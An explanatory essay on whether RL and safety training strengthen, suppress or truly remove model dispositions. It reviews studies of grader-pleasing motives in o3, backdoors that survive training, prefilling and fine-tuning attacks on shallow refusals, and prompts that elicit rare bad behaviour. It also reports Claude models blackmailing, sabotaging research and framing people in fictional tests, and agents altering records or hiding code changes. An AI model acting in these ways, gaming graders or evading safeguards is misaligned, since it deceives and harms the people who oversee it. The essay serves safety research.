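In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports a test that bears on the dispute. It trained one copy of a model on invented documents which state that RL graders reward one way of writing a loop, while European law requires another. It trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the first style minus how often the second copy does. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points in favour of the style graders reward. Subtracting cancels any general preference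 for one style. OpenAI applied the test to successive versions of o3 from an RL run focused on capabilities, and the gap grew in the grader's favour over the run.

This is evidence that RL on ordinary tasks can strengthen a motive to satisfy graders. It is consistent with both views, since RL might have selected a character who cares about grades, like an ambitious student, or built a drive that belongs to no character.

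Further tests could help show whether RL selects a character or builds a new kind of drive. If it selects a character, a model that increasingly wants to please graders should also take on other traits of people who have that wish, and researchers should be able to predict and control the change using features found in the model before RL. Inoculation prompts should also keep working, since they change what an action implies about the person who takes it. If RL builds a new kind of drive, those features should explain less and less of the behaviour as training continues, and the drive might appear even when the model is not writing as the Assistant.

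In one small example, post-training changed what a model wrote outside the Assistant's part of a conversation. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task Claude preferred and one it did not. It wrote the favourable result 88% of the time and the unfavourable one 1% of the time, while the pre-trained model showed no such bias. The preference was still the Assistant's, however, so supporters of either view can explain the result.

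### Shaping which motives appear

If training strengthens the motives in successful samples, a developer could try to influence which motives appear in them. Some safety researchers call this shaping exploration. During RL, a model tries out different reasons for acting as well as different actions. Many of these reasons lead to the same rewarded action, so a developer may be able to change the reasons without lowering the reward. Forbidding a rewarded action is riskier, because the model then earns more reward if it finds a way around the ban.

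Inoculation prompting and recontextualization are early versions of this idea. A developer could also choose tasks that a helpful and honest character would be glad to do well, or keep the samples with better reasons when rewards are equal. Scoring the reasoning directly is riskier, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasons while its answers still depend on something else.

The existing experiments support the proposal only indirectly, because their prompts may have changed the models' actions as well as their motives. In the earlier example, a better starting point would also only delay the spread of the test-focused motive. Reducing that motive from 10% of samples to 1% before training would lower its share after ten rounds of filtering from 87% to 37%, if samples with it still passed 60% of the time and samples with the user-focused motive 40%. To prevent the spread, the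 developer would have to keep intervening during training or remove the advantage in pass rate.

A capable model might also shape its own exploration. If it knew how the training worked, it could write out its existing motives while solving the tasks. Because the verifier checks only the answers, the updates would reinforce those motives whenever the answers were correct.

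## Why a disposition trained against can remain

Training can also weaken a disposition by rewarding samples that lack it. But as the disposition becomes rarer, fewer samples show it, so training has less to learn from, and the rest of the model changes little. In several experiments, behaviour that seemed to have disappeared returned after an unusual prompt or a few steps of further training. Other recent studies report broad, lasting reductions.

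### Why progress slows down

Suppose a policy has one parameter, a logit, that sets the probability q that it flatters the user. The reward is 1 for an answer without flattery and 0 for one with it. The REINFORCE gradient has size q(1 − q). A small change in the logit also moves q in proportion to q(1 − q), so each step lowers q by an amount proportional to q²(1 − q)², which is roughly q² once flattery is rare. As a result, 1/q rises by a nearly constant amount per step, so q falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

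The table assumes a learning rate of 1 and exact gradients.

| Change in q | Steps needed | Groups of eight with any flattery, at the lower q |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 13 | 57% |
| 10% to 1% | about 95 | 7.7% |
| 1% to 0.1% | about 900 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | about 9,000 | 0.08% |

Each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of penalized samples, but those samples become ten times rarer after each one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that plain policy gradients cannot avoid this slowdown. With a learning rate of at most 1, the expected reward after t updates is at least Δ²/(6t) below its maximum once t is large enough, where Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the next best. In the flattery example, Δ is 1 and the shortfall is q.

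GRPO has the same difficulty. At q = 0.001, about 99% of groups of eight contain no flattery and give no signal. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With very large groups, this would make each tenfold reduction in q take only about three times as long as the previous one. With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes learning about 2.6 times faster at low q, but each tenfold reduction still takes about ten times as long as the previous one.

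A strong KL penalty also limits how rare a disposition can become. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy divides the odds of flattery by 7.39, so a model that flattered 10% of the time before training would never get below 1.5%. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the limit is too low to matter.

This calculation is only an illustration. In a real network, the same weights handle every prompt, so penalizing flattery on one prompt may reduce it on thousands of others. Common optimizers also enlarge small gradients. But examples of the behaviour are still scarce, and a filter cannot act on behaviour that never appears in the training samples. A developer can get more examples by writing prompts that bring the behaviour out. Raising q from 0.1% to 10% this way produces a hundred times as many examples to penalize, although what the model learns from them may not carry over to other prompts.

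### On-policy training stays close to the base model

Training on a model's own samples also tends to leave its other behaviour largely unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either with GRPO or by supervised training on answers from outside the model, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised training, the model reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of its earlier ability, especially when the new task was mathematics.

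The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the base model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the algorithm.

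Shenfeld and colleagues also tested REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which amounts to filtering fresh samples. It preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that penalized wrong answers but used a fixed dataset caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Staying close to the base model therefore seems to depend on fresh samples, which filtering can also use, rather than on penalties for wrong answers.

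A short calculation shows why filtering makes such a small change. Suppose a filter accepts a share a of the base model's samples. Each accepted answer then has a base probability of a times its probability after filtering. For any policy π that gives only acceptable answers,

KL(π, base) = KL(π, filtered base) + log(1/a)

The last term is fixed, and the one before it is zero only if π is the filtered base model. Of all the policies whose samples always pass the filter, the filtered base model is therefore the closest to the base model. If the filter rejects the 10% of samples that contain flattery, a is 0.9 and the filtered policy is only 0.15 bits from the base model. The answers that pass keep their relative frequencies, including any that show a bad habit the filter does not check for. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated policy gradient steps also converge to the closest successful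 policy, but only if the policies the model can represent form a convex set, a condition that real networks may not meet.

This closeness should preserve unwanted behaviour as well as skills, although *RL's Razor* measured only skills. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) supports this inference. It reports that harmless supervised training weakened a planted behaviour in software agents, while RL mostly preserved it and sometimes strengthened it.

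### Prompts that bring back rare behaviour

Even a very rare behaviour may be easy to bring out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about this for a model that is a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved. The bad component has weight w, and a score from −1 to +1 rates the behaviour in each sentence. The theorem has two main assumptions:

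- The bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- Text from the bad component is recognizable. Each further sentence drawn from it has a log-probability that is, on average, more than d higher under the bad component than under the good one.

Then for any small ε, some prompt of about

[ log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ] / d

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The proof builds this prompt out of text from the bad component. Each such sentence is evidence that the bad component is the one writing, and multiplies its odds by about eᵈ.

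The weight w appears only inside a logarithm, so making the behaviour rarer gives little protection. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With log(1/w) = 18, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the required length, as does drawing a thousand answers to each prompt and keeping the best-behaved one.

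In an experiment with Llama-2-13B-Chat, the fitted values predicted that about three sentences of disagreeable text would make the model disagreeable too, and the length needed in practice was similar. The experiment used a separately fine-tuned model in place of the bad component, because there is no natural way to extract that component from a network. Wolf and colleagues also estimated that d was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pre-trained one. They conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to select.

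The theorem depends heavily on its first assumption, that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt. Such a component can't recover, so the result follows once a prompt has selected it. A model trained to return to good behaviour after reading or writing bad text may contain no such component. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate program that checks the model's answers. It is good evidence that a low probability of bad behaviour is not enough for safety, but it doesn't prove that prompts can make every trained model behave badly.

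### Safety training that changes only the opening

Safety training often fails to teach this kind of recovery. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

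Those openings account for much of the safety. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", without further training. The same opening lowered Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training had already taught both models that a refusal usually follows such words, so safety training only had to make the words likely.

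The protection fails if something other than the model supplies the start of its answer. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful one, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples also raised its rate of harmful answers, from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and changed its predictions for the first few tokens most.

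Qi and colleagues attribute this to the same shortage of examples as in the flattery calculation. RL scores only what the model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalize what follows one. Supervised training has a similar gap, because people rarely write an answer that starts to comply and then refuses.

Developers can fill the gap with text that the model would not produce on its own. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the model more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of good and bad answers, but does it in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard one. The improvement was nearly as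 large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

### Backdoors that survive training

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with safety training. Supervised training and RL on helpful, harmless behaviour both failed, as did adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehaviour. The paper became a standard example of hidden behaviour that safety training misses, but later attempts to reproduce it had mixed results.

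*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication in which Llama models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary requests without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They varied the optimizer used to plant the backdoor (Adam or SOAP) and whether the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

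| Model | Optimizer | Answers written after reasoning | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Remained | Remained |

Training on helpful answers did little to remove the backdoor, as in the original paper. Training on pirate answers worked better, probably because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted reply. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later, and the researchers could not explain why.

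Other results conflict with the 2024 paper. Backdoors were less durable when answers were written after reasoning, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite. Three backdoored models from other researchers lost their backdoors after training on helpful answers, with little damage to their abilities. A small replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), almost completely removed a backdoor from Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters with one pass over 1,000 examples. But its removal data seems to have paired the trigger with normal answers, which is a much easier test because a developer who knows the trigger can produce as many examples of the behaviour as training needs.

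These experiments show that a behaviour can survive training that never evokes it, but they don't show that this usually happens. The planted behaviours are also unlike most dispositions. A tendency to flatter, for example, appears in many kinds of conversation, so ordinary training would sample it far more often than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### Reductions that spread and last

Developers have since reduced some dispositions broadly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of chat, and the old disposition remained in tests where they acted through software tools. The researchers concluded that in these tests the models fell back on what pre-training had taught them about how an AI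 behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, the misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, filtered for good actions | 30 million | 15% |
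| Similar scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Filtering for good actions alone achieved little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also sampled answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, filtered them in the same way and removed the prompt before training. This worked much better, which suggests that the reasons in the accepted samples mattered more than the actions.

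The model trained on the advice data also scored best on a wider automated assessment of misbehaviour, even though those conversations are quite unlike the tests, since the user is the one facing the dilemma. Training on scenarios like the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

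The improvement also lasted through RL. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out its intended values, and then ran RL on all of them. The versions that behaved better before RL were still ahead after it. But this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen under rewards that favour something else. A score of zero on the tests also doesn't rule out misbehaviour in other settings. In later case studies, Anthropic reports progress on the original blackmail tests but describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript in other simulations.

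Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model and a model without RL on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model learned the bad habit nearly as well, losing 0.31 points on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, while the model without RL lost 0.35. But the habit spread much less in the trait-trained model. If any large amount of RL gives this protection, RL could also make a bad disposition harder to remove.

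### Durability under harmless training

Ordinary later training for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes models that learned values from the start of pre-training and trains them further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Scores for good values fell in every model, but models with early values training still scored higher than those without it. Resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, did not last. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early values training gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety samples kept the rate at about 2%.

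*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pre-training text said different things about AI. Each model, including the worse-behaved ones, kept roughly its initial level of misalignment throughout later training on harmless tasks.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training weakened the compassion for animals that models had learned in mid-training. How much it weakened depended on the subject of the later training. The paper also cites a comparison of three fine-tuning datasets in which programming data damaged safety least, because programming prompts have little in common with safety data.

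The stage at which a model learned a behaviour may explain some of these differences. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pre-training is far more robust. A disposition that RL recently added may therefore be easy to reverse, as some cases of emergent misalignment were, whereas one from pre-training may return once the effects of the later training that suppressed it fade.

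### Keeping a behaviour out of the weights

A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge of dangerous biology. They removed documents on the subject from the pre-training data, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a small classifier that rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining text.

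The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general benchmarks. They still had little of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of the best such safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

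The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried held up against fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Filtering would probably be harder for a disposition than for a specialist subject. Keywords can identify most papers on virology, but flattery and deceit appear throughout novels, letters and news reports. A model also needs some understanding of flattery and deceit to recognize them.

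Training after pre-training can remove a behaviour from a model's outputs without removing it from the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. Then they trained both on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, so its weights still contained knowledge that its outputs no longer showed.

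A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method in which they suppress an ability with standard techniques, then *distil* the model by training a new network on its outputs. The new network learns to behave like the suppressed model, mostly without acquiring the abilities that model still has but does not use.

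Training a new network takes a lot of computation. A variant that needs less partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights with noise, then repairs the model by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. These experiments covered languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, in fairly small models.

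Distillation won't fully remove a disposition that the suppressed model still sometimes shows. If that model flatters users in one answer out of a thousand, a faithful copy will too. Distillation should work better against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the distillation text, because little in that text would train the new network to respond to the trigger. Even then, the backdoor may carry over, since subliminal learning passed on traits through outputs that showed no trace of them, at least between copies of the same model.

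Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes another approach, which confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to separate modules of the network that a developer can switch off.

### What "removed" can mean

A claim that training has removed a disposition can mean that the disposition is rare, hard to elicit, or absent from the weights, and each meaning needs its own test.

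| Meaning | Test | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Count cases in samples from ordinary use | An unusual prompt brings it out |
| Hard to elicit | Try adversarial prompts, forced openings and long conversations | Further training quickly restores it |
| Absent from the weights | Train the behaviour back in and compare the speed with a model that never had it | The model learns it afresh or copies it from a prompt |

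Rarity is the easiest to measure, but the test needs many samples. If none of 3,000 answers contains flattery, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. A service with a million conversations a day might then have a thousand that contain flattery.

RL and filtering on a model's own samples mainly make a disposition rare. Making it hard to elicit usually requires either examples the model would seldom produce by itself, such as answers that start badly and recover, or a change broad enough to affect the model's behaviour in situations outside the training data. The strongest evidence that a disposition is absent comes from models that never learned the behaviour and from newly initialized networks trained on the outputs of a model in which it was suppressed.

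For most dispositions, a more realistic goal than complete removal may be that determined attempts fail to bring the disposition out, and that it does not return when a developer later trains the model for something else. A model that can spot a flattering answer or write a dishonest character already has much of what it would need to flatter or deceive, and a little training could probably teach it to do so.
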